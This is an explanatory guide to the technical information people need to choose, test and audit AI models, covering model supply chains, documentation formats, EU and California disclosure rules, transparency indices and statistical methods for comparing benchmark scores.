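# The technical information developers and evaluators need to select, debug and audit AI models

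## Who needs technical information about a model, and for what

Technical information about an artificial intelligence (AI) model covers how its developer designed and trained it, how well it performs, where it fails, how uncertain its answers are, and how it has behaved in use. Companies need this information to choose a model and to fix the products they build on it. Testers and auditors need it to judge whether a system is good enough and safe enough to use. Most of it comes from the organisation that trained the model, but the people who need it often work elsewhere.

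### What a model consists of

A model is a large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, process text in small pieces called tokens. An LLM predicts how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far (Liao and Vaughan, 2023, *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*). It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, one token after another.

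The predictions depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. During training, a program runs the model on text from an enormous collection, compares its predictions with the tokens that come next, and slightly adjusts the weights to make those tokens more probable. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the model computes as intermediate results when it processes a particular input, so they change with every word.

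Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. This changes the model's weights, while a prompt (the instructions and examples a user types in) does not. A base model is a trained model that others adapt or build products on. Its developer has often already done some post-training on it, which shapes how it answers and behaves.

Outsiders get access to a model in one of two ways. Some developers publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. Others keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send inputs and receive outputs. API customers see the answers and sometimes a few extra numbers, but not the weights or activations.

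The most useful of those extra numbers are log-probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a possible next token, or piece of text. If a model completing a line of code gives the token "range" a probability of 0.9, its log-probability is about −0.1, using the natural logarithm. A token with a probability of 0.01 would get about −4.6. The sum over all the tokens in a passage measures how well the model predicted the passage, and a sum closer to zero means a better prediction. Benchmarks, which people use to compare models, instead measure performance on a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

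### One model in several hands

In March 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model that Moonshot AI had trained in Beijing and whose weights it had published. Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further, first on a large body of text that was mostly code and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. A third company, Fireworks AI, ran the model on its machines during the reinforcement learning, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor then put Composer 2 into its coding tool, where programmers at other companies use it.

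One organisation can fill several roles in the chain. Moonshot is the model developer. Cursor is both the fine-tuner and the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use with real people or real work. Cursor's staff act as quality assessors when they check whether the system is good and safe enough to use. They do this partly with a private benchmark drawn from their own engineers' coding sessions. External evaluators work outside the model developer and test a model or check the developer's claims. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the successor, Composer 2.5.

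Cursor needed technical information to choose an open-weight model. Its researchers compared Kimi K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Kimi came first on coding knowledge, answering 83.2% of questions correctly against 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek came first on keeping track of a file through many edits and on predicting the text of Cursor's private code. Cursor still chose Kimi, for its overall strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's infrastructure. The code-prediction measure is a sum of log-probabilities, and the researchers give no figure on it for the five closed models they also tested, presumably because those models' APIs do not supply log-probabilities.

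Further training also made the information Moonshot had published out of date. On Cursor's private benchmark, the base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%, so the base model's test results were a poor guide to how the product would perform at Cursor's kind of work. Whenever an organisation fine-tunes a model, the next organisation to use it needs new test results for the altered model as well as the history of the original.

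Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own new model without telling customers that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. An outside developer discovered the base model by intercepting the tool's traffic and reading a model identifier that contained the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the finding within hours, and a co-founder conceded that the omission was a mistake. VentureBeat adds that Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for this one too. Customers were therefore able to learn where the model came from only because of an oversight. Cursor now names Kimi K2.5 on its product page for Composer 2.5 but has not disclosed the additional training data.

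Other companies have similar chains. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and one of them handles about 80,000 guest and host conversations a day (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). The delivery company DoorDash told investigators in the US Congress that it had 25 Chinese model families in production. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that replacing a model built into a larger system might take up to six months. A company that discovers late that a base model is unsuitable may therefore need months to replace it.

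Those figures come from an inquiry by two congressional committees. In the resulting report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The report is a political case against dependence on Chinese technology, but its point about tracing a model's origin applies to open-weight models from any country.

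### What 71 practitioners asked for

Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, interviewed 71 people who develop or use LLMs in 10 private organisations about their work. The interviewees included engineers, researchers, designers, product managers, customer-service staff, legal and risk teams, and some end users. The researchers recruited them through their own professional network and referrals from those contacts. This convenience sample is useful for finding a variety of needs but poor for estimating how common each one is.

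Each interview lasted about 45 minutes. The researchers first asked about daily activities, then about concerns, difficulties and needs related to the harm AI systems can cause. They then introduced the words "explainability" and "transparency" and asked what they meant to the person. Participants named needs themselves instead of choosing from a list, so a low percentage means that few people mentioned a need, though many more might have agreed with it if asked.

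Design decisions behind the LLM came up most often (53%), followed by why the system produced a particular output (47%). Fewer mentioned basic explanations of what an LLM is (24%), its limits (22%), how customer data is handled (20%) and the decisions behind its evaluation (18%). The ability to trace errors and outputs came up in 9% of cases, and a log of inputs and outputs in 4%. Overall, 2% mentioned confidence values for individual outputs, compared with 14% of developers.

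These percentages are hard to interpret because the paper does not state what they are percentages of. The base cannot be all 71 interviewees, because one person would be 1.4% and two would be 2.8%, and neither rounds to 2%. A base of 45 or 55 people would reproduce every figure in the list. On either base, 2% is one person, and the "14% of developers" who asked for confidence values is almost certainly one developer out of seven. By the same arithmetic, the end-user category contains one person. The ranking at the top is probably sound, since the gap between 53% and 24% is more than a dozen people, but comparisons between job groups rest on very few people.

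In interviews, Balayn and colleagues found that developers, algorithm researchers and quality assessors often wanted technical facts to help them select a model to fine-tune, debug the overall system or identify potential harms. (The paper gives confidence values as an example of what these groups frequently mentioned, although the count for confidence values is one.) Designers and product managers wanted material they could pass on, such as guidance for customers on responsible use, or evidence for an ethics board that the company handles customer data properly.

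The paper uses an example to show how these requests are connected. A researcher at one company picks another company's open model because its training data resemble the intended application. The legal team then has to ask the model's developer how it collected the data and whether it respected licences and data labellers' labour rights. A third company buys the finished system, and its quality team needs explanations of the outputs to decide whether the system works well enough. All three need information about the same model from someone at another company.

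Two findings limit what anyone can conclude from stated needs. First, the quality assessors reported that, from their position in the chain, they could not find out who an LLM's customers and end users were. They needed to know this to test the model properly, including for social biases. Discussions of transparency mostly focus on information passing from the developer to the user, but here the testers lacked information about the users. For example, an assessor who doesn't know that many users write in a second language has no particular reason to test for it.

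The second is that people do not ask for information they do not know exists. Several deployers admitted that they did not know what harms AI systems might cause and so could not ask about them. Many items from earlier research on transparency never came up in the interviews, even though the interviewees were decision-makers. Balayn and colleagues conclude that perceived needs alone are not enough to decide what developers should have to disclose. For the same reason, the 9% for tracing errors, at the bottom of their list, is weak evidence that tracing matters little, because someone who has never had a good record of a system's runs may not think to ask for one.

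The study is also an early one, presented as a first report at a 2024 workshop. *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on 71 interviews, describes the analysis as still in progress. The 2024 list includes logs of inputs and outputs but has no entry for the steps in between, such as the hundreds of tool calls (searches, file edits, commands) that a system like Composer 2 can make on one job.

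### Sorting needs by task

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues against grouping people who need information about a model by job title. It reviews research on interpretability, the effort to make a model's behaviour understandable to people, and separates what people know from what they are trying to do. Its scheme has two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it. Under these are seven objectives, including debugging, complying with regulations and contesting a decision. The third level has five concrete tasks, such as assessing whether one prediction is reliable or learning a model's strengths and limitations. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues applied the scheme to 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them.

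Their main objection to role-based lists is that people in the same role can have different needs, and people in different roles can have the same ones. An auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as the engineer who built the system, despite having far less training in machine learning. A doctor and a patient both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need quite different explanations. One task can also serve several objectives. For example, knowing where a model is weak helps an engineer improve it and a doctor decide how far to rely on it.

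Balayn and colleagues did find that people's answers were influenced by their role, their prior knowledge and the people they work with. The two results are compatible if role mostly affects what people think to ask for, while the task determines what they need. Cursor's needs are consistent with this explanation, because they changed with the task. It needed log-probabilities on its own code when it chose a base model, and records of realistic coding sessions when it tested the finished model.

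None of the seven objectives in the 2021 scheme covers choosing among ready-made models. Liao and Vaughan give that choice a prominent place, because the party that adapts an LLM often did not build it and may have only API access. They say people also need information to adapt a model, write prompts for it and discover its risky behaviours. Chen (2024), in *AI Governance Roundtable #2*, reports a similar view from a discussion among officials, companies and academics in Singapore, that deployers need more detail on data and model design than users do, partly because they may retrain the model themselves. Liao and Vaughan offer a research agenda built on earlier studies and Chen summarises a meeting, and neither counts how many people have each need.

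Liao and Vaughan also propose judging any piece of information by whether it helps someone reach their goal. More information is not always better by that standard. In earlier work with collaborators, they evaluated two common interpretability techniques with data scientists looking for faults in training data and models. They found evidence that the techniques could hinder this work by making people too confident in the model.

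The table below therefore starts from tasks, and names the roles that most often carry them out.

| Task | Who does it | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a model suits a purpose | Deployers, fine-tuners | Intended use, design decisions, training data, known limits, licence, name of any base model |
| Comparing candidate models | Deployers, fine-tuners | Benchmark scores and the conditions of each test, cost, speed, results on the organisation's own tasks |
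| Deciding when to rely on an answer | Deployers, quality assessors | Confidence values or log-probabilities, and how often answers at each confidence level were right |
| Finding where errors cluster | Quality assessors | Errors by user group, input and type, and facts about who the users are |
| Choosing a base model to fine-tune | Fine-tuners | Weights or a fine-tuning service, training history, performance on the organisation's own data, running costs |
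| Finding the cause of a fault | Developers of the system | A step-by-step record of the run: inputs, settings, model outputs, tool calls and results |
| Explaining a behaviour of the model itself | Model developers, researchers | Training data, weights, activations |
| Auditing a model or a developer's claims | External evaluators | The model at a suitable level of access, internal test results, documents, code, staff to question |
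| Finding harms after release | Deployers, external evaluators | Usage records, complaints, incident reports, the version of the model in use at the time |

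## Reading a model's documentation and finding what it leaves out

Some facts about a model are hard to discover by testing it. A company can send a model thousands of questions and still not know which data it learned from, or whether it has changed since last month. The company depends on the developer's documentation for those facts.

### What each kind of document is for

A model card is a short, structured document that describes a model's intended use, test results and limits. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and it is now the usual one on Hugging Face, a leading website for sharing models, which stores the card in the same folder as the model. A company can use the intended-use section to rule out a model before spending money on testing, and the test results to draw up a shortlist. An evaluator can use the limits to decide what to test first.

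Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to record where a dataset came from, how people collected it, whether there was consent and what the data are meant for. Fine-tuners choosing a model and legal teams checking licences need this information. A datasheet doesn't describe how a model trained on the data behaves.

System cards are the long reports that accompany leading models. They cover the risks of the whole product, including its safeguards, so they matter most to someone deciding whether a system is safe enough for a particular use. They also take a lot of work to keep up to date and are hard to compare. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) rates how well each format supports comparison between projects, and gives model cards "medium" and both datasheets and system cards "low". The scale reserves "high" for standardised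 numerical scoring, which the paper's own proposed format offers, but the low rating for system cards seems fair, because two developers can each write a hundred pages without reporting any of the same tests.

### What the law requires, and who receives it

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can serve many different products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model developer must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities and give a separate set to downstream developers, the organisations that build products on the model. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. The main authority is the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and national regulators request documents through it.

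The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum information that downstream developers must legally receive about a model. This includes its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters (roughly, weights), licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The Commission says the purpose is to help these developers understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but the list includes neither test results nor known limitations.

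The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives model developers one way to comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks who should receive each item of information. The table groups the main items.

| Item on the form | Downstream developers | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, versions, any base model | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses, acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
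| Number of parameters | A range | Exact figure for the AI Office, a range for national regulators |
| Type and broad origin of the training data, how the developer cleaned them | Yes | Yes |
| Languages, regions and subjects the data cover | No | Yes |
| Steps taken to find biases in the data | No | Yes |
| Training method and reasons for design choices | No | Yes |
| Computing power and energy used in training | No | Yes |
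| Hardware, software and tools needed to use the model | Yes | No |
| Test results, known limits, training cut-off date | No such field | No such field |

The form provides less than the annex on one point. Under the annex, downstream developers get the number of parameters, while the form gives them only a range such as "100B–500B". The row on languages probably matters more in practice, because a company planning a Finnish-language product does not automatically learn whether the training data included much Finnish.

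A downstream developer can ask for information that the documentation form leaves out, and this right may be more useful to it than the form itself. Model developers who sign the Code commit to publishing a contact for such requests and to supplying further information that a downstream developer needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits for its own product, normally within 14 days and subject to trade secret protection. They must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after release, which helps anyone trying to find out what changed.

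Two exemptions leave gaps. Developers who release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence don't have to write either set of documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act, but they must still publish a training summary. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, so most fine-tuners don't have to give their customers any model documentation under these rules. Those above the threshold have to document only their own changes.

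As of December 2026, all of these duties apply, except to models that reached the EU market before August 2025, which have until August 2027. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The dates for the model-documentation duties did not change. According to the same timeline, following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only official technical standards could do that, and by October the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

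California's AB 2013 is narrower and is meant for the public. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of generative AI systems that California residents can use. They must provide a high-level summary of their training datasets. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the summary includes the data's sources, when the developer collected the data, whether collection continues, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

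xAI sued to stop the law and in March 2026 failed to get a temporary block. It appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The law remains enforceable for now. Another California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework on how they assess risks and to send the state confidential quarterly reports on catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes.

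### Six questions to put to a card

The order matters here, because a good answer about the wrong version is useless.

1. Which exact version does the document describe? On Hugging Face, "Llama-3.1-8B" and "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct" are separate models, as are "DeepSeek-R1" and "DeepSeek-R1-0528". Compare the full name on the card with the one the product or API uses, and look for the name of any base model.
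2. What did the developer intend it for? Look for uses the developer rules out as well. If the card has none, the developer may simply not have considered yours.
3. What did the model learn from, and up to what date? A model with a January cut-off will not know about a price change in March unless the system supplies it. The EU form has no field for this date, but an AB 2013 summary should show when the developer collected the data.
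4. How did the developer test it? Note who ran each test, on which version, with which settings, and whether the test questions could have been in the training data.
5. What are its known limits? "May contain biases" is a disclaimer. "Accepts at most 1,024 tokens" is a limit that someone can plan around.
6. What changed since the last version? Check the date of the card against the date of the model, and save a copy.

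Each blank then becomes either a test to run or a question for the developer.

One version of Meta's Llama 4, an open-weight model from 2025, is called "Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct". The name identifies it as the Scout variant and as post-trained to follow instructions. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documentation of five leading models and found that Meta's emphasised safeguards, critical risks, environmental footprint and fine-tuning behaviour. It also covered quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely so the model runs on cheaper hardware. This gives a fine-tuner plenty of practical help, but questions about training and testing are harder to answer because Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025). The fine-tuner can use the weights to run its own tests, but not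 to reconstruct the training data.

Mamirov and colleagues found that the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model from the same year, had the most extensive safety-evaluation sections of the five. These sections cover biological risk, cybersecurity, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and report attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. A quality assessor can see which dangers OpenAI looked for. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose about their flagship models, gave OpenAI no points for model information, a category that includes basic facts such as size, components and architecture.

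The fourth question needs the closest reading in any system card, because even a long account of testing can leave out how hard the testers tried. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that these cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail on their methods. It adds that evaluators or companies sometimes publish more elsewhere, so it is worth searching for the evaluator's own report.

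### What Hugging Face cards leave out

The largest study of what model cards contain is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). It covered all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them, or 42.8%, although the paper's text gives 44.2%. But the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers then searched each card for keywords that mark standard sections. Training was the most common section, appearing in 74.3% of cards. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Limitations and evaluation sections were more common among the 100 most downloaded models, but still only 39% covered limitations and 47% evaluation.

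A heading does not guarantee useful content either. Of the limitations sections, 27.2% discussed limits of the model itself, which is about 5% of all cards. Evaluation sections mostly gave a single score for a whole test set, which can hide poor results for particular groups of people. Software automatically filled in about 85% of the environmental sections. This is somewhat encouraging, because it means a tool can add facts to a card that the developer would have left out.

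These rates may be somewhat too low, because keyword searches miss unusual headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards, including 97 for usage information and 52 for evaluation. Over 90% of these cards covered evaluation metrics and about 65% covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. The gap between 15.4% and 90% is too big for unusual headings alone to explain. The sample probably contained better-known models, and *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that popular models tend to have fuller cards.

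Model cards are still often incomplete. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) scored 97,940 automatically generated bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. Overall completeness averaged 54 out of 100, but the model-card part averaged only 19.5%. This measure differs from Liang's, so the two results can't show whether cards have improved. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that even among the sixteen notable open releases it examined, none included the full data recipe.

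Users notice what a model's documentation leaves out. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) labelled 662 discussion threads about 38 popular Hugging Face models. Documentation and example code came up 72 times. Difficulty running the model came up more often (121 times), and the researchers say poor documentation makes that worse. Benchmarks came up only 12 times, and some users could not reproduce published scores.

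### What the Transparency Index measures

The cards on Hugging Face come from thousands of small developers. For big companies, the main source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards one point for each of 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies and reports an average score of 40.69 (given as 40 in the abstract and 41 on the website). IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for basic model information.

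The most poorly covered topics included training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. Companies published many test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a high score may partly reflect memorized answers.

The average in 2024 was 58, and Stanford's headline is that transparency is declining. Much of the drop could come from changes in the Index. The 2025 edition added indicators, such as ones on how companies acquire data, and made several old ones stricter, so a company could lose points even if it published the same information as before. It also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49.

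In 2024 companies had to submit reports and could use them to publish new facts, which accounted for much of that year's improvement. In 2025 only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and the Index team gathered the information on six of the companies it scored. A low score therefore partly reflects a company's unwillingness to take part.

Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, a high scorer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but stopped in 2025. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its commitments. I put more weight on cases like these than on the 17-point fall, because they do not depend on how the indicators were written.

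The choice of criteria matters just as much when comparing studies. Mamirov and colleagues rate xAI's documentation at around 80% complete, while xAI scores 14 out of 100 in the Index. Their scheme gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI's documents for its Grok 4.1 model cover at length, and three language models assign the marks by majority vote. The Index gives far more weight to data, computing power and effects on society. Timing may also contribute to the gap, since Stanford's team had finished scoring before October 2025. A buyer worried about misuse and a lawyer worried about copyright could reach opposite conclusions about xAI's openness from the same documents.

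Completeness scores don't measure the quality of the testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for reporting test results, warns that developers may present a high score as evidence of good evaluation.

### Whether a better card changes what people do

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a very short one. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and 40 minutes' work. The researchers measured the change in downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, then subtracted the change for 92 similar models that got no new card. This removes any rise or fall that affected both groups.

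The model cards were added in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch of 26 models, average weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the cards made no visible difference. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group.

The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. That explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November 2022, inside the three-week window for both batches and for the comparison models. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular could account for the 29%. The experiment is suggestive at best, and it doesn't show whether people with better cards choose more suitable models, which is more important. More downloads could even be a bad sign if a good card should have deterred some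 of those people.

### Why developers withhold information

Companies argue most strongly that disclosure would help their competitors. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, the state's training-data transparency law, called training datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A rival who learned which data sources worked, and in what proportions, could skip months of costly experiments. This is a good argument for keeping the detailed data mix secret, but a much weaker one for withholding a high-level summary. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the judge who refused to block the law criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

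IBM's score shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. IBM gives outside researchers enough detail to replicate its training data, and lets auditors see the data. But it sells mainly to other businesses, which can insist on documents before they buy, and it may have less to lose from disclosure than a company with a leading model. The four business-focused companies in the Index were considerably more open than the rest, which suggests that customers' demands make companies more open.

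Security is a sound reason to withhold some details. A step-by-step account of how a tester got past a model's safeguards would help attackers. The number of attempts, the version tested and the tester's name would help them very little, and an assessor needs all three to judge the result.

Keeping documentation up to date also takes work. Models change quickly, and Mamirov and colleagues point out that engineers, safety staff and communications teams each hold part of the information, so documents fall behind. The 40-minute cards show that writing up known facts takes little time. Running new safety tests takes more work, and a small developer can reasonably say that it has no results to report. It could still write "not tested" on the card so that readers don't have to guess.

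When a developer leaves facts out of a model's documentation, each company that adopts the model has to repeat tests the developer may already have run. Some facts it cannot recover at all, such as whether the test questions were in the training data. The case for disclosure is strongest for facts that are useless to a rival and unavailable elsewhere: the exact version, the cut-off date, the test settings, the known limits and what changed. Most of these would fit on a single page, yet the EU's form has no field for several of them.

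## Comparing candidate models by their test scores

A hypothetical company runs a service desk and wants a model to send each customer message to the right team. Its staff have labelled 1,000 past messages with the correct team. Model A gets 820 of them right and model B gets 790, so A leads by 3 percentage points, but B is cheaper to run. The company has to decide whether A's lead is real and would continue on next month's messages.

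### How far chance can move one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool. Another draw would include easier or harder questions and give a different score. The standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that variation. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, then

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

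Model A's standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 79.6% to 84.4%. If the company repeated the test many times with fresh messages, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain A's true accuracy.

Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science test, has only 198, so a score of 80% is uncertain by about 5.6 points in either direction. The formula becomes unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it then underestimates the uncertainty. For example, if a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

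### Comparing two models on the same items

The simplest way to compare A and B is to treat their scores as coming from separate samples:

SE of the difference = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

This comes to about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 points. Because the interval includes zero, the company could not rule out on this evidence that the models are equally good.

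But both models were tested on the same messages, and a message that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the two models' results on each message.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 755 | 65 |
| A wrong | 35 | 145 |

On 900 messages the models were both right or both wrong, so those messages give no reason to prefer either. If only A is right on b messages and only B is right on c, then

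SE of the paired difference = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n )

With b = 65 and c = 35, the standard error is about 1.0 point, and the interval for A's lead runs from about 1.0 to 5.0 points. The company now has good evidence that A is better at this task.

The totals alone were not enough to settle this. If only A had been right on 165 messages and only B on 135, the scores would still be 820 and 790, but the paired interval would be about −0.4 to 6.4, which includes zero. A buyer should therefore ask for results on each item as well as the overall score.

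If item-level results aren't available, the standard error of a single model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are close on many benchmarks. In the service-desk example, this rule gives 1.2 points, while the true paired standard error is 1.0. Wang tested the rule only on benchmarks that mark answers as correct or incorrect.

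Both formulas assume that the items are independent, which fails when several come from the same conversation or ask about the same text. Miller's remedy is to calculate the error by group, or cluster. Subtract the average score from every item's score, add up the results within each cluster, and call these totals T₁, T₂ and so on. Then

clustered SE = √( T₁² + T₂² + … ) / n

To compare two models, evaluators can replace each score with the difference between the models' scores on that item. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If the company's 1,000 messages came from 200 conversations of five messages each, and A got either all or none of the messages in each conversation right, the standard error of its score would rise from 1.2 to 2.7 points.

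It is better to work out the number of items before testing. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula is roughly

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired differences) / (gap)²

The variance here is about 0.1, so the company needs around 860 messages to detect a 3-point gap and 7,800 to detect a 1-point gap. A benchmark with 500 tasks is unlikely to detect a 1-point gap between two models.

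Models also give different answers from one run to the next, because they pick among probable tokens partly at random. Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models scoring about 50% must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to distinguish them. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. The company could therefore run each model five times and average the results for each message, but its sample size would still be 1,000 messages, not 5,000.

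Some testers lower the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, to get the same answer every time. Miller advises against it. The scores look steadier, but lowering the temperature also changes how the model behaves. At temperature zero, a model that normally gets a question right 60% of the time would always get it right, and one that gets it right 40% of the time would always fail. If an API supplies log-probabilities, a tester can instead use the probability of the right answer as the score, provided the model answers without a chain of thought.

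### Settings that change the score

These calculations account for chance, but developers can also run the same benchmark in different ways. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, describes how three companies ran that benchmark. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks with a planning tool, then tested Claude 4 on all 500 without it. It later turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials, then went back to 5 for the next models. OpenAI used 477 tasks, and Google averaged 10 trials on what seems to be the full set.

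Leaving out 23 of the 500 tasks can by itself change a model's score. A model that scores 75% on the other 477 could score anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how it does on the omitted 23.

Three sources measure the effect of individual settings on test scores: Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, and *Every Eval Ever* by Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026). In the table, "scaffold" means the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step.

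| Setting changed | Benchmark and model | Effect on the score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and temperature | GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss | 74% to 80%, within the noise | Epoch AI |
| Testing software | MMLU (general knowledge), LLaMA 65B | 48.8 or 63.7 | Batzner and colleagues |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | Up to 11% | Epoch AI |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15% | Epoch AI |
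| Type of API | tau-bench (simulated customer service), MiniMax's model | 23 points, by MiniMax's own account | Epoch AI |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), a Claude model | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Memory | SWE-bench, a Claude model | 1.5 points | Anthropic |

Scores on simple tests are easier to reproduce. Epoch AI found that developers' GPQA-Diamond scores matched independent runs, even though popular testing programs word the prompt differently. Test setup has large effects mostly when the model uses tools over many steps. An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it.

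Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench under six resource limits with the same model and scaffold. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level cut crashes from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, with no clear change in the score. Above that level, the score rose because the model could install large packages and run heavy programs that had previously exhausted the memory. Only the tighter test rewarded economical programming. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the models' test setups match.

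Comparing scores requires just as much care about the number of attempts each model gets. A model that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, so a "best of five" score is a poor guide to how it will perform in a product that gets one try. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far more tokens than usual. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they raised the limit from the typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. They also let models submit more than one answer and, in one version of the experiment, told the models whether each answer was correct.

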